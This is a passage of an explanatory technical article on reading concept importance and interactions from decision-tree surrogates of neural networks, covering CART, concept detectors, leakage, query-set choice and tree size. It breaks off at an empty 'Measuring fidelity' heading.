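# Reading concept importance and concept interactions from decision-tree surrogates of neural networks

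## What a surrogate tree over concepts is and what people read from it

A surrogate tree is a small decision tree that a researcher trains to copy the outputs of a larger model that people cannot follow, in the hope that they can follow the tree. Here the larger model is a neural network, usually an image classifier. The tree splits on concepts, which are properties that a person can name and recognise in an input, such as "wheel" or "grass". People then read the tree as an account of the network. They take the concepts near the top to matter most to the network's outputs, and two concepts on the same branch to act in combination. Those conclusions may not hold even if the tree copies the network well.

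### Networks, layers and activations

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of steps called layers. An input image is a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel in each colour. Each layer computes many weighted sums of the numbers it receives, applies a simple function to each sum (a common one replaces negative values with zero), and passes the results to the next layer as a new list. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts the weights over many examples until the network's outputs mostly match the labels that people gave. The last layer produces a raw score for each class, called a logit, and the network labels the image with the class that has the highest logit.

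An inner layer's activations are the numbers it produces for a given input. They differ from one image to the next, whereas the weights stay fixed once training ends. An image network can have many millions of weights, and individual weights and activations need not correspond to anything people have a word for, so people can rarely interpret the network by reading these numbers directly.

### How CART grows a decision tree

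A decision tree classifies an input through a sequence of tests, starting at the root, the single node at the top. Each test, called a split, divides the inputs that reach a node into two groups and sends each group down its own branch to another node. A node without a split is a leaf, and every input that ends there receives the same label. A node's depth is the number of splits above it, so the root has depth 0 and a tree of depth 2 applies at most two tests to any input. A path is the sequence of test results from the root to one leaf. *ReasonX* (2026), a paper on reasoning over explanations of this kind, describes a path as a conjunction of split conditions, which amounts to a rule such as "no wheel and some grass, therefore dog".

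In an invented example, each of a hundred photographs has the label "car" or "dog" and a note of whether a wheel is visible and whether any grass is visible.

| Wheel | Grass | Photographs | Label "car" | Label "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| yes | no | 25 | 23 | 2 |
| no | yes | 45 | 0 | 45 |
| no | no | 15 | 12 | 3 |

The usual way to grow a tree from such a table is CART (short for Classification and Regression Trees), which the statistician Leo Breiman and three co-authors published in 1984. The programming library scikit-learn uses a version of it, and scikit-learn's *Decision Trees*, the library's guide to the method, gives the mathematics. CART needs a measure of how mixed a group of inputs is. For classes, the common choice is Gini impurity:

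Gini = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + p_K²)

where p_k is the share of the group that has class k. The value is zero when the whole group has one class, and for two classes it reaches its maximum of 0.5 when they are equally common. For every possible split of a node with n inputs, CART computes the weighted impurity of the two groups that would result,

(n_left / n) × Gini(left) + (n_right / n) × Gini(right)

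and it keeps the split for which this number is lowest.

In the example, the root holds fifty cars and fifty dogs, with an impurity of 0.5. A split on "wheel" separates forty photographs with a wheel (38 cars, 2 dogs, impurity 0.095) from sixty without (12 cars, 48 dogs, impurity 0.32). The weighted impurity is 0.4 × 0.095 + 0.6 × 0.32 = 0.23, a drop of 0.27. A split on "grass" would lower it only to about 0.31, so "wheel" goes to the root.

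CART then repeats the search separately within each group. Among the sixty photographs without a wheel, a split on grass lowers the impurity from 0.32 to 0.08. Among the forty with a wheel, the same split would lower it by only 0.003 and change no label, so a stopping rule that requires a larger gain leaves this group unsplit. The finished tree labels a photograph "car" if there is a wheel, "dog" if there is grass but no wheel, and "car" if there is neither.

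Computer scientists call this procedure greedy because it picks the best split at each node without considering the splits that will follow. It is used because finding the best tree as a whole is NP-complete, according to scikit-learn's documentation, so no known method solves every case quickly as the problem grows. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) describes greedy methods like CART as the long-standing norm and adds that their short-sighted choices often lead to trees that are less accurate or less simple than they could be. A concept's place in the tree therefore depends on how it compares with the other concepts at that node, on one set of inputs and under one measure of purity.

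### The network's outputs as labels

Suppose that "car" and "dog" in the table are a network's outputs for those hundred photographs, whether right or wrong. The same steps give the same tree, but it now approximates the network, including its mistakes. To build a surrogate tree, we run the network on a set of inputs, record its outputs, and fit a tree to them. The tree's fidelity is the share of inputs on which it agrees with the network, which here is 95 in 100.

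The approach goes back to TREPAN, an algorithm from Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996). Many earlier methods for extracting rules from networks required a special architecture or training procedure, and others assumed that each hidden unit behaves like an on-off switch. TREPAN treats the network as a black box, using only the class returned for each input, so it works equally well on models that are not networks.

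Craven and Shavlik saw another advantage in having the network, which is that it can label new inputs. When a tree grows from a fixed set of examples, every split divides them, so the lower splits are based on very few. TREPAN generates random new inputs that satisfy all the splits above a node and has the network label them. In their experiments, every split was based on at least 1,000 inputs. TREPAN also differs from CART in that it scores splits by gain ratio, a measure from information theory, and allows a single split to take the form "at least two of these three conditions hold".

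They tested TREPAN on four data sets. On the heart disease data, the network classified 84.5% of unseen patients correctly. A tree that the standard C4.5 algorithm grew from the patients' true diagnoses was correct for 71.0%. The TREPAN tree, which learned from the network's outputs, was correct for 81.8% and agreed with the network on 94.1% of patients. The networks were small, with at most one hidden layer. The heart data had only thirteen variables, and a doctor could presumably interpret a split on any of them.

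### Why concepts replaced pixels and raw variables

A photograph has no such variables. A split on the brightness of one pixel would be useless to a reader, since the same pixel may show a tyre in one image and sky in the next. Splits on neuron activations do not help much either. An example tree in *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) tests whether neuron 15 of the second layer has an activation of at most 0.68, and then whether neuron 9 has one of at most 0.34. In that work, the leaves indicate whether a nameable feature is present, but the splits give only neuron numbers and activation thresholds.

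Chyung, Tsang and Liu (2019), in *Extracting Interpretable Concept-Based Decision Trees from CNNs*, objected that the nodes of earlier trees over activations do not necessarily convey any meaning. (A CNN, or convolutional neural network, is a common type of image network.) They put a set of concept detectors between the network and the tree. Each detector is a small classifier that takes a layer's activations and returns yes or no for one concept, and the tree receives only those answers. In the tree they print, "wheel" leads to "car", and "eyebrow" without "wheel" leads to "person". Mutahar and Miller (2022), in *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree*, describe the same shift across the field, from explanations based on pixels to ones based on concepts, and they too fit a tree to concepts extracted from an image network.

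For tabular data, the motive was instead to deal with overlapping variables. *Concept Tree* (Renard, Woloszko and colleagues, 2019) uses 134 monthly indicators of the American economy. Such indicators overlap heavily, as with unemployment among men, among women and among the young. A surrogate may pick one of several related variables arbitrarily, and a reader who sees only that one gets a false impression of simplicity. *Concept Tree* therefore groups related variables and builds each split from the variables of a single group. It calls these groups "concepts", which is not the sense used here. Craven and Shavlik used the word in a third sense, for the whole function that a network has learned.

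### The two customary readings

People usually read the tree of cars and dogs as showing that "wheel" matters more to the network than "grass", because "wheel" is higher in the tree. They also read it as showing that the two concepts interact, because one is directly below the other. Two concepts interact, roughly, when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. This is true of the tree, where grass affects the label only when there is no wheel. A reader might then suspect that the network identifies dogs partly by the grass around them, and might want to correct this.

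Hall (2018), in *On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning*, states both conventions. Variables that appear "high and often" in the surrogate are "assumed to have high importance" in the model, and variables directly above or below one another are assumed to have potential interactions. Hall was then at the software company H2O.ai, whose product documentation contains the same two rules. *Task 8*, part of the company's Driverless AI tutorial, applies them to a model of credit-card default. The variable at the root records how late a customer's repayments were in September 2005, and the tutorial infers from its position that it is probably the pivotal one. This shows only that the convention is common. The tutorial does not test the inference, and its R² of 0.84 measures only how closely the tree tracks the model.

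Chyung and colleagues make much the same claim for concept trees, writing that the tree can indicate which concepts are important to a model and how they interact. They measured how often the tree and the network agreed, but they did not alter a concept to see whether the network's output changed accordingly.

Hall demonstrates the method on simulated data where the right answer is known. The true class is 1 whenever X₁·X₄ + |X₈|·X₉² is at least 0.42, apart from random errors in about 15% of the labels, and eight other variables are pure noise. Hall trained a boosted model (a sum of many small trees) on these data and fitted a single surrogate tree to its outputs. X₉ and X₈ featured prominently in the surrogate, along with X₄ and X₁, which agrees with a separate calculation of how much each variable contributed to the model's predictions. A surrogate can therefore identify the important variables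 correctly, though this is only one example, and Hall built it to illustrate the method. Hall also read from the tree an interaction of X₉ with X₄ and X₁, but the formula only adds the term containing X₉ to the term containing the other two. The boosted model may have learned such an interaction, the cut-off at 0.42 may have created one in the labels, or the tree may just have had to place its next split somewhere, and the tree diagram would look the same in all three cases.

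### The tree, the outputs and the computation inside

Much of the trouble with surrogate trees comes from treating three questions as one: what the tree does, what the network's outputs depend on, and what the network computes internally.

Anyone can see what the tree does by reading it. In the example, grass changes the tree's label if and only if there is no wheel. Vidal and Ferry distinguish models that people can inspect directly from explanations added afterwards to models they cannot inspect, and they warn that the added explanations can be misleading or unstable. A surrogate tree is a model that people can inspect directly, but it is also an added explanation when they use it to describe the network.

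A network's outputs depend on a concept if changing that concept in the input would change them. Suppose that the network responds to fur, but nobody put "fur" on the list of concepts. Most of the dogs in the hundred photographs stand on lawns, so grass predicts the network's outputs well and CART selects it. If the lawns were painted grey, the network would still output "dog". The tree would have the same fidelity of 95 in 100 on the original photographs, but the reader would be wrong to suspect that the network relies on lawns. Hall concedes that there are few theoretical guarantees that a surrogate truly represents its model, and advises people always to check its error. That is sound advice, but a low error would not reveal this mistake. Intervening on the concept, by changing it and running the network again, would reveal it.

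A tree that matches a network's outputs does not establish how the network computes them. For example, a network's last step might start from 1, add 3 if there is a wheel, subtract 2 if there is grass, and output "car" when the total is above zero. The totals for the four rows of the table are 2, 4, −1 and 1, so the network outputs car, car, dog and car, the same labels as the tree. A second network that checks for a wheel first, and checks for grass only if there is no wheel, would also output these labels. The surrogate has "wheel" at the root in both cases, but that order matches a sequence of steps only in the second network.

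A surrogate can closely match a model's predictions without relying on a similar decision structure, as *Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) points out. The paper compared twelve ways of simplifying random forests, which are models made of many decision trees, and scored agreement in predictions separately from agreement in the variables used. The two scores ranked the methods differently. On the classification benchmarks, a rule-extraction method called inTrees performed best overall, while in the classification simulations, a method that picks the forest's most typical tree matched the forest's use of variables most closely. This comparison is fairly easy for forests because their splits can be counted. A neural network has no splits to count, so a claim about its inner workings needs evidence from the activations themselves.

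## Choosing the concepts and detecting them inside the network

CART needs a table with one row per input and one column per concept. The hundred photographs of cars and dogs came with such a table, but most photographs do not, and filling one in by hand for thousands of images would be tedious. Concept detectors fill it in instead. Each detector fills one column, using the network's activations at one inner layer for each image in the query set, the set of images used to build the tree. With detectors for "wheel", "grass" and "eyebrow", an image might get the row (1, 0, 0), and the tree must predict the network's output, such as "car", from those three numbers alone.

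The tree can split only on concepts that have a column in its training data, and CART treats every value in a column as correct. Much of what the tree shows therefore depends on earlier choices about which concepts to include and how to detect them.

### Training a linear detector

To build a detector for "wheel", we need images labelled by whether a wheel is present. These can come from a different collection than the query set. Chyung and colleagues used Broden, which has more than 60,000 images and nearly 1,200 concept labels for things like objects, materials and colours. Most of the labels mark regions of pixels, so the researchers counted a concept as present in an image if any pixel had its label. They dropped concepts with fewer than 1,000 examples, which left about 200.

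They then ran these images through ResNet-50, a standard image network with four main blocks of layers, and stored the activations. One image can produce a very large number of activations, so they reduced the number by averaging over positions in the image and by principal component analysis, which replaces many correlated numbers with a few combinations that keep most of the variation.

Most images contain no wheel. If 5% contain one, a detector that always returns "no" is right 95% of the time but useless. Chyung and colleagues therefore matched the images that had a concept with an equal number of randomly chosen images that lacked it.

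A linear detector computes a weighted sum of the activations a₁, a₂ and so on:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_n a_n + b

The classifier multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and returns "yes" if the total score is above zero. Fitting adjusts the classifier's weights and b so that its answers match the labels as well as possible, and does not change the network's own weights. For example, suppose there are two activations with weights 1.5 and −2, and b is −1. An image with activations 2 and 0.5 scores 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, so the classifier returns "yes". An image with activations 0.5 and 1 scores 0.75 − 2 − 1 = −2.25, so it returns "no".

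The last step is to measure each detector's accuracy on images not used for fitting. With balanced classes, guessing gives 50% accuracy. Chyung and colleagues discarded every detector below 75%, and detectors for colours were generally the most accurate.

A detector that passes the 75% cut-off can still be wrong most of the times it answers "yes", because the query set is not balanced. Suppose a detector is right for 84% of images with a concept and 84% of images without it, and the concept appears in 20 of 1,000 query images. The detector finds about 17 of the 20 but also answers "yes" for about 157 of the other 980, so only about one "yes" in ten is correct. A split on that column would mostly separate false positives from the other images. The query images also came from another collection, Natural Images, which has class labels but no concept labels, so the accuracy measured on Broden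 may not hold there.

### Which layer, and why linear

Researchers usually try several layers and keep the one where the detectors do best. Chyung and colleagues got the highest average accuracy, 0.844, from the third block of ResNet-50, and the trees built on that block also matched the network best. In *Towards Automated Concept-based Decision Tree Explanations for CNNs*, Elshawi, Sherif and Sakr (2021) used the same architecture and found the fourth block best, with an average of 0.97. The two results do not really conflict, because Elshawi and colleagues explained a network trained on scenes, and their concepts were groups of image parts with similar activations in that network. A linear detector should have little trouble telling such groups apart. For text, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found layer 20 of the language model Gemma-2-9B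 best for detectors on raw activations. No rule about depth carries over from one network to the next, and one layer may not suit every concept. Chyung and colleagues suggested combining the best detectors from different layers but did not try it.

A nonlinear detector, such as a small neural network, can find concepts that no weighted sum picks out, but it may compute the concept itself instead of reading it from the network. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) explains why using information theory. A layer cannot add information about the input, but it can make some of that information easier to extract, much as a photograph is easier to use than an encrypted copy. A detector flexible enough to find wheels in raw pixels could also find them in an early layer, before the network has computed anything about wheels. When a linear detector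 finds a concept, it is more likely that the network computed it, although the network may not use it.

McGrath and colleagues checked this with two controls that would suit any concept tree. They trained linear detectors for chess concepts, such as whether a player still has both bishops, on each of the 20 main layers of the chess program AlphaZero. As one control, they trained the same kind of detector on the raw board position, and found that many concepts were easier to read from the inner layers than from the board. As the other, they fitted detectors to random numbers, because a detector with access to a layer's 16,384 activations might be able to separate arbitrary sets of positions, and its success with a real concept would then mean little.

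### Lists labelled by people

A list like Broden's gives every column a name from the start, but the people who labelled the images had other purposes in mind. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested how much the choice of labelled images matters by explaining the same scene classifier with two parts of Broden, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images). One of their methods predicts the network's output from a weighted sum of concepts. For the class "hockey arena", the top concepts were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, and plaything and road with Pascal. For "corn field", "dog" was among the top concepts with Pascal but not with ADE20k. Dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k images.

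The detectors changed too. For 32 concepts common enough in the combined data, Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted one linear detector on each collection and compared the weights by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of weights point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The average was only about 0.08, although the detectors performed reasonably well on their own collections. A column's name therefore does not determine what its detector responds to, and detectors labelled "sheep", "cow" and "elephant" can respond to dirt fields. The two "ceiling" detectors might still agree about a given photograph, because activations overlap so much that very different weights can give similar answers.

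These experiments used weighted sums, individual neurons and detector weights, not trees. A tree built from the same columns would presumably have the same problem. Ramaswamy and colleagues advise choosing labelled images that resemble the network's training data, but admit that few such collections exist.

They also found that many concepts are harder to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain. They measured this with average precision, which is high when a detector ranks images that contain a concept above those that do not, and adjusted it to a common base rate. The median was 7.6% for Broden concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. The gap was wider for 200 bird species, at 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species. The scene "bathroom" reached 43.3%, while the concepts that explained it ranged from 39.9% for "toilet" down to 9.6% for "screen door". It seems unlikely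 that a network recognises bathrooms by first detecting screen doors, which are much harder to detect.

Different base rates explain much of the gap between the 7.6% and the average accuracy of 0.844 that Chyung and colleagues report for concepts from the same collection. They tested on balanced data, whereas Ramaswamy and colleagues set the rate at 1 in 365, where false alarms far outnumber correct detections. The comparison with classes is also somewhat unfair to the concepts, because each concept detector was a linear model on existing activations, while the whole network was trained on the scene classes. Still, Ramaswamy and colleagues' advice to use only concepts that are easier to learn than the classes is stricter than a 75% cut-off and would probably remove many columns.

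A shorter list would also help the reader. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 people to mark which concepts were present in an image. With 8 concepts to check, people recognised 71.7% of those present and took 17 seconds per image. With 32, they recognised 56.8% and took 46 seconds. When offered explanations with 4 to 64 concepts, 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% preferred 64. The researchers conclude that 32 is the upper limit, though that figure depends partly on the sizes they offered. Their explanations were also weighted sums, in which every concept counts for every image. A tree of depth 5 has at most 31 splits, and a reader following one image through it checks at most five concepts.

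### Concepts discovered from image parts

If no suitable list exists, the concepts can come from the images themselves. Elshawi and colleagues start from the image they want to explain and pick the 100 images with the most similar activations out of 1,000 random ones. A segmentation program cuts each of these into parts, such as a stretch of sea or a tree. Each part goes through the network alone, and a clustering algorithm groups parts with similar activations. They discard clusters that are small or whose parts come from only a few images, then train a linear detector for each remaining cluster, using an equal number of parts from other clusters as negative examples. The detectors then return yes or no for each of the 100 whole images, and a tree learns to predict the network's output from those answers. Mutahar and Miller also extract the concepts for their tree, TreeICE, automatically.

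In one example, the network labels an image "coast", and the tree reaches the same label through "mountain" and "sea". The tree applies only to similar images, so another photograph gets another tree and perhaps other concepts. The accuracy of 0.97 also calls for caution, because the detectors learned from separate parts, each enlarged to the size of a full image, while the tree uses their outputs for whole photographs.

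Clustering does not guarantee that a person can name the result. Elshawi and colleagues showed 30 people groups of parts from the clusters next to random groups and asked which was more meaningful, and 87% chose the clusters. That suggests the parts in a cluster belong together, but the study did not test whether people would agree on a name for them, and the name is what a reader of the tree sees.

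### Sparse-autoencoder features in language models

In language models, the usual way to discover concepts is a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that takes the activations x at one layer, converts them into a much longer list z in which nearly all values are zero, and reconstructs the activations from that list. One common version trains it to minimise

‖x̂ − x‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where x̂ is the reconstruction. The first term penalises errors, and the second penalises large or numerous values in z. Each position in z is a feature, and the hope is that each feature is active for one concept. People, or another language model, look at the texts that activate a feature and write a description of it.

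In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues reported early work at Anthropic on such features as inputs to classifiers, and asked readers to treat it like remarks at a lab meeting. Kantamneni and colleagues ran a much larger test on 113 yes/no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. For each task, they fitted a linear detector to the 16 or 128 autoencoder features that differed most between positive and negative examples. They compared it with five kinds of detector fitted to the raw activations. When they selected whichever method did best on validation data, adding the autoencoder detectors to the options slightly lowered the average test score. Adding them did not help when examples were few, classes were unbalanced or some labels were wrong. On texts that differed from the training texts, the autoencoder detectors often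 did worse than plain logistic regression.

Some of the selected features were odd. For detecting the phrase "living room", the eight features that differed most included one described as covering objects and materials from scientific experiments. A tree could easily use such a feature as a split.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, attribute the poor results to reconstructions keeping less information than the original activations. They argue that sparse autoencoders are better suited to finding concepts that nobody thought of in advance, although they also mention newer positive results for known concepts. For concept trees, this suggests that a detector trained on labelled texts is the safer choice when we already know we want a column for "sports", while autoencoder features can supply candidates when we do not know which columns to include.

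There seems to be no study that fits a surrogate tree to a language model's autoencoder features. Kantamneni and colleagues used boosted trees, but only on raw activations. For networks on tabular data, *XNNTab* (2025) works in the opposite direction, learning simple rules over the original variables to describe when each feature is active. *Decision Trees with Features*, an undated tutorial from the AI interpretability company Goodfire, suggests that practitioners have at least tried combining trees with autoencoder features.

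In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) extracted 6,144 features from a classifier of news articles and counted a feature as present if any word or word fragment in the article activated it. Each article then has a row of yes/no values and a classifier output, which is all that CART needs. They ranked the features one at a time by how they relate to predictions and errors, rather than growing a tree. Most of the five doctoral students who tried the tool wanted to look at several features together. A tree would allow this, but it would not improve the features themselves, whose quality some of the students doubted.

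### Graded scores and leakage

The detectors for concept trees described so far return yes or no. Chyung and colleagues suggested that graded values might raise accuracy and make the trees easier to interpret. A graded value can be more informative, since a photograph may show a single blade of grass or a whole lawn. But a detector's score measures how strongly the activations match its weights, not how much of the concept is present.

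Fifteen of the photographs show neither wheel nor grass, and the network labels twelve of them "car" and three "dog". A tree over yes/no values cannot separate these two groups, but it can if the wheel detector returns a probability instead. The cars, photographed from above or cut off at the doors, get about 0.4, because the detector partly responds to features common to cars in general. The dogs get about 0.05. A split at 0.2 separates the groups perfectly and raises the tree's fidelity from 95 to 98 in 100. A reader would see "wheel" appear a second time in the tree and conclude that wheels matter more than they had seemed to, although none of these fifteen photographs shows one.

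This is leakage. Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, define it as

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where y is the class, c the yes/no concept values and ĉ the graded scores. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, so the formula gives the uncertainty about the class that the scores remove after the yes/no values have done what they can. For a group with class shares p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …). With twelve cars and three dogs, it is 0.72 bits. After the split on the wheel score it is zero, so the score leaks 0.72 bits there.

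Ragkousis and Parbhoo study concept bottleneck models, networks that predict concepts first and then predict the class from those concepts alone. Their method grows a tree on human annotators' yes/no labels. At each leaf, it replaces the labels of the concepts already on the path with the detector's graded scores and tries to grow the tree further, with the same minimum number of examples per leaf. Every example at that leaf has the same yes/no values for those concepts, so a further split on one of them can come only from extra information in its score. This extra information is the leakage, and the drop in entropy at that split measures it.

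One leaf of the yes/no tree contains two species, the red-bellied and the red-headed woodpecker, which the tree cannot tell apart. The detector for "solid breast pattern" gives the red-bellied woodpecker a probability below 70% and the red-headed woodpecker a higher one, so a split on that probability separates them. Both species have the same yes/no value for breast pattern, so the probability must reflect some other difference between the birds.

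The effect can be large. A small network identified 46.3% of handwritten digits from yes/no values for coarse concepts such as thickness and slant. When the concept scores and digit predictions were trained together, a network of the same type identified 98.2%, but the accuracy of the concepts fell from 89.9% to 83.4%. The scores had come to encode which digit was in the image, although they were still labelled as shape measurements.

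Detectors for a surrogate tree learn only from concept labels, so they have less room for leakage. Yet when Ragkousis and Parbhoo trained detectors this way on pictures of birds, a tree with graded scores identified 55.6% of the species, against 46.5% for a tree with yes/no values. In a surrogate, the scores also come from the activations of the network whose output the tree predicts, which probably makes leakage easier, especially in late layers. Yes/no values reduce leakage but do not remove it. For example, if the wheel detector wrongly returns "yes" for most cars without visible wheels, its errors also carry information about the class.

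### When a concept is missing from the list

Leakage is worst when the concept list is incomplete. Ragkousis and Parbhoo added groups of bird concepts step by step and found that total leakage fell as the list became more complete. With few concepts, the yes/no tree was small, and graded scores could extend more of its leaves. Elshawi and colleagues instead removed the ten concepts whose clusters were most compact, and their trees' accuracy on the images used to build them fell from 92.4% to 75.3%.

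Two images with identical rows of yes/no values end at the same leaf of any tree, so if the network gives them different outputs, the tree must get at least one wrong. The yes/no columns therefore limit a tree's fidelity to the share of images whose output is the most common one for their row. For the cars and dogs, that is 15 + 23 + 45 + 12 = 95 out of 100. The small tree already reaches this limit, so a deeper tree would not help. Only new concepts or better detectors could let a tree match the network on the other five photographs.

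The count cannot be used to find a missing concept that has a good substitute in the table, as fur does in grass. All 45 photographs with grass and no wheel have the output "dog", so there is no sign in the table that a column for fur is missing.

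## Growing the tree and measuring how well it copies the network

CART can grow the surrogate tree from the concept values and network output for each image in the query set. This is quick, but the result depends on which images we use, how large we let the tree grow, and how we measure its agreement with the network.

### A concept tree for four kinds of photograph

The experiment by Chyung and colleagues is a good model of the procedure because every part of it is standard. They took a ResNet-50 trained to classify ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and adapted it to the smaller task of sorting the 6,899 photographs of Natural Images into eight classes. They retrained only the last layer, which could change how that layer weighs what the earlier layers compute, but not the earlier layers themselves. So if the third block of layers represents wheels, it learned to do so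 from ImageNet.

They used as columns the Broden detectors that had passed their 75% cut-off on the third block, and fitted scikit-learn's version of CART to the resulting rows. Running the detectors and growing the tree took at most a few seconds.

The tree that Chyung and colleagues print covers four of the classes (flower, dog, car and person), with 3,499 photographs in total. It has a maximum depth of 5, a minimum sample size of 20 and a fidelity of 0.9134. One path leads from "wheel" to "car", and another leads from "eyebrow" without "wheel" to "person", which they consider a natural and logical explanation. They also suggest that such a tree could expose a bias if it contains a concept that should not matter.

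They did not test this reading on the network, and it could be wrong. Cars have bumpers, windscreens and number plates as well as wheels, and a network that relied on those would probably give a very similar tree. The reading of "eyebrow" is even less certain, because the detector learned from whole images, and nearly every image with an eyebrow also shows eyes, a nose and skin. The detector may respond to faces in general.

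### Choosing the query set

We can expect a surrogate tree to match the network only on inputs like those in its query set. Broden would be a poor query set for the network above, because it gives one of its eight labels to every image, even a photograph of a bathroom. The tree would waste some of its splits on predicting whether the network labels a bathroom "airplane" or "motorbike".

Marton, Lüdtke and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining neural networks without access to training data*, give an example of a tree that copied a network well on invented data but badly on real data. The network predicts from 23 variables whether a credit-card client in Taiwan will default. They treated the training data as unavailable, invented 10,000 clients by random sampling, and fitted a CART tree to the network's outputs for them. The tree agreed with the network on 82.7% of the invented clients but on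 only 25.3% of the real ones. Its first split tested whether one past payment had exceeded 373,000, which was true of only 6 of the 30,000 real clients. Of the rest, 29,928 ended at a single leaf labelled "default". A reader would have taken that payment for the most important variable, and could not have detected the mistake from the tree's fidelity on the invented clients.

Across eight data sets and three ways of generating inputs, the average fidelity of such trees on real data ranged from 59.7% to 73.2%. Marton and colleagues argue that small trees are affected most, because they have few splits and any used on inputs that never occur are wasted. Their evidence is mixed, since more complex trees, which combine all the variables at every split, did better with two of the sampling methods but worse with the third.

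The query set should therefore resemble the inputs people will give the network. It can be a large collection of unlabeled photographs, since the network supplies the outputs and the detectors supply the concepts. The mix of photographs also matters, because a split on a concept that appears in few of them cannot remove much impurity.

A shortage of photographs matters most near the leaves. If the four-class tree had all 32 leaves that depth 5 allows, its 3,499 photographs would average 109 per leaf, and some leaves would have far fewer. Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN avoids this shortage by creating new inputs, but it samples each variable separately, using its distribution in the training data, so it can produce combinations that no real patient has.

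Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, sample more realistically. They first describe the training data as a mixture of bell-shaped clusters, which preserves some of the relations between variables. At each node they draw new inputs from the part of this mixture that satisfies every condition on the path, label them with the model, and choose the split that lowers Gini impurity most. With enough samples, the result approaches the tree that a greedy method would grow from unlimited data. The sampled trees matched the model more closely than plain CART on all twelve problems compared, though sometimes only slightly. For a network that classifies skin diseases, the sampled tree scored 0.997 and CART 0.964. For one that classifies breast tumours, the scores were 0.956 and 0.949 respectively.

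These methods do not apply directly to concept trees. Bastani and colleagues can write down a new patient as a list of numbers and run the model on it, but an image network cannot run on a row such as "wheel, no grass, no eyebrow" because it needs an image. The simplest substitute is to run the detectors on a much larger collection and keep the photographs that reach the node. The number of photographs needed grows quickly with depth. If each split sends half of the photographs each way, only one in 32 reaches a given node at depth 5, so finding 1,000 of them takes about 32,000 photographs. Bastani and colleagues raise the same objection to an older method for tabular data, which generates inputs at random and discards those that do not meet the node's conditions.

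### Depth, leaf size and pruning

A deeper tree can copy the network more closely, but the maximum number of splits roughly doubles with each level, from 31 at depth 5 to 1,023 at depth 10. Chyung and colleagues found that fidelity rose steeply at first and levelled off beyond about ten levels. On their four classes, the tree of depth 5 did almost as well as deeper ones. Mutahar and Miller tried depths from 2 to 24 with ten bird species and also saw little gain beyond 10. Both experiments had few classes, so their results don't make ten levels a general rule. A tree needs at least one leaf for every class it predicts, so a network with 1,000 classes would need a depth of at least 10 even if each class took only one leaf.

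A minimum leaf size prevents CART from making a leaf for a handful of images. If a leaf contains 20 images and the network labels 14 of them "dog", the true share of dogs among such images could easily be 20 percentage points higher or lower than 70%. But with a minimum of 20, CART cannot split on any concept that appears in fewer than 20 query images, even if that concept completely determines the network's output for those images.

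Pruning removes splits after the tree has grown. The version that belongs to CART looks for the smaller tree that minimises

R(T) + α × (number of leaves)

where R(T) is the tree's error, here the share of inputs on which it disagrees with the network, and α is the price of a leaf. Suppose that CART had split both groups of the hundred cars and dogs on grass, giving four leaves and five disagreements. Removing the grass split below "wheel" saves a leaf and adds no disagreements, so any α above zero removes it. Removing the other grass split would raise the disagreements from 5 to 14, so it stays unless α exceeds 0.09. We can choose α by trying several values and measuring fidelity on images that had no part in growing the tree.

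Another option is to limit the number of splits and let the tree grow wherever a split is most useful. TREPAN expands the leaf n with the highest value of

reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

which is the estimated share of all inputs that reach the leaf and disagree with the network there. A leaf with 40% of the inputs and a fidelity of 0.95 scores 0.02, and one with 10% of the inputs and a fidelity of 0.6 scores 0.04, so TREPAN expands the smaller leaf first. Craven and Shavlik stopped at 15 splits. The resulting tree may be deep on one side and shallow on the other, which suits a network that is simple for most inputs and complicated for a few.

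Any limit on the tree's size also determines which concepts the reader sees. *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017), a shorter workshop version of the same work, describes a random forest that predicted whether breast cancer would return within 24 months. The forest's data wrongly included the time until the cancer returned. Trees of only seven nodes were enough to expose the mistake. The researchers extracted ten trees from different random splits of the data, and this variable appeared in all ten and at the root of six.

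A small tree is more likely to miss a weaker influence. Ten other forests predicted students' grades on a 20-point scale, and gender appeared in seven of the ten extracted trees, at the fourth or fifth level. In the forests behind those seven trees, average predictions for male and female students differed by 0.31 to 0.70 points. In the three forests whose trees omitted gender, they still differed by 0.11 to 0.32 points. A concept's absence from a small tree is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use it.

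A better search may also give higher fidelity for a tree of the same size. Vidal and Ferry cite several studies in which accuracy on new data rose by a few percentage points when programs searched for the best whole tree instead of choosing one split at a time. The trees in those studies predicted true labels, but the same programs could presumably fit a network's outputs. One recent method they describe, SPLIT, searches thoroughly in the upper levels and uses greedy splits near the leaves. It might suit surrogate trees well, because people look for the important concepts in the upper levels.

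### Measuring fidelity

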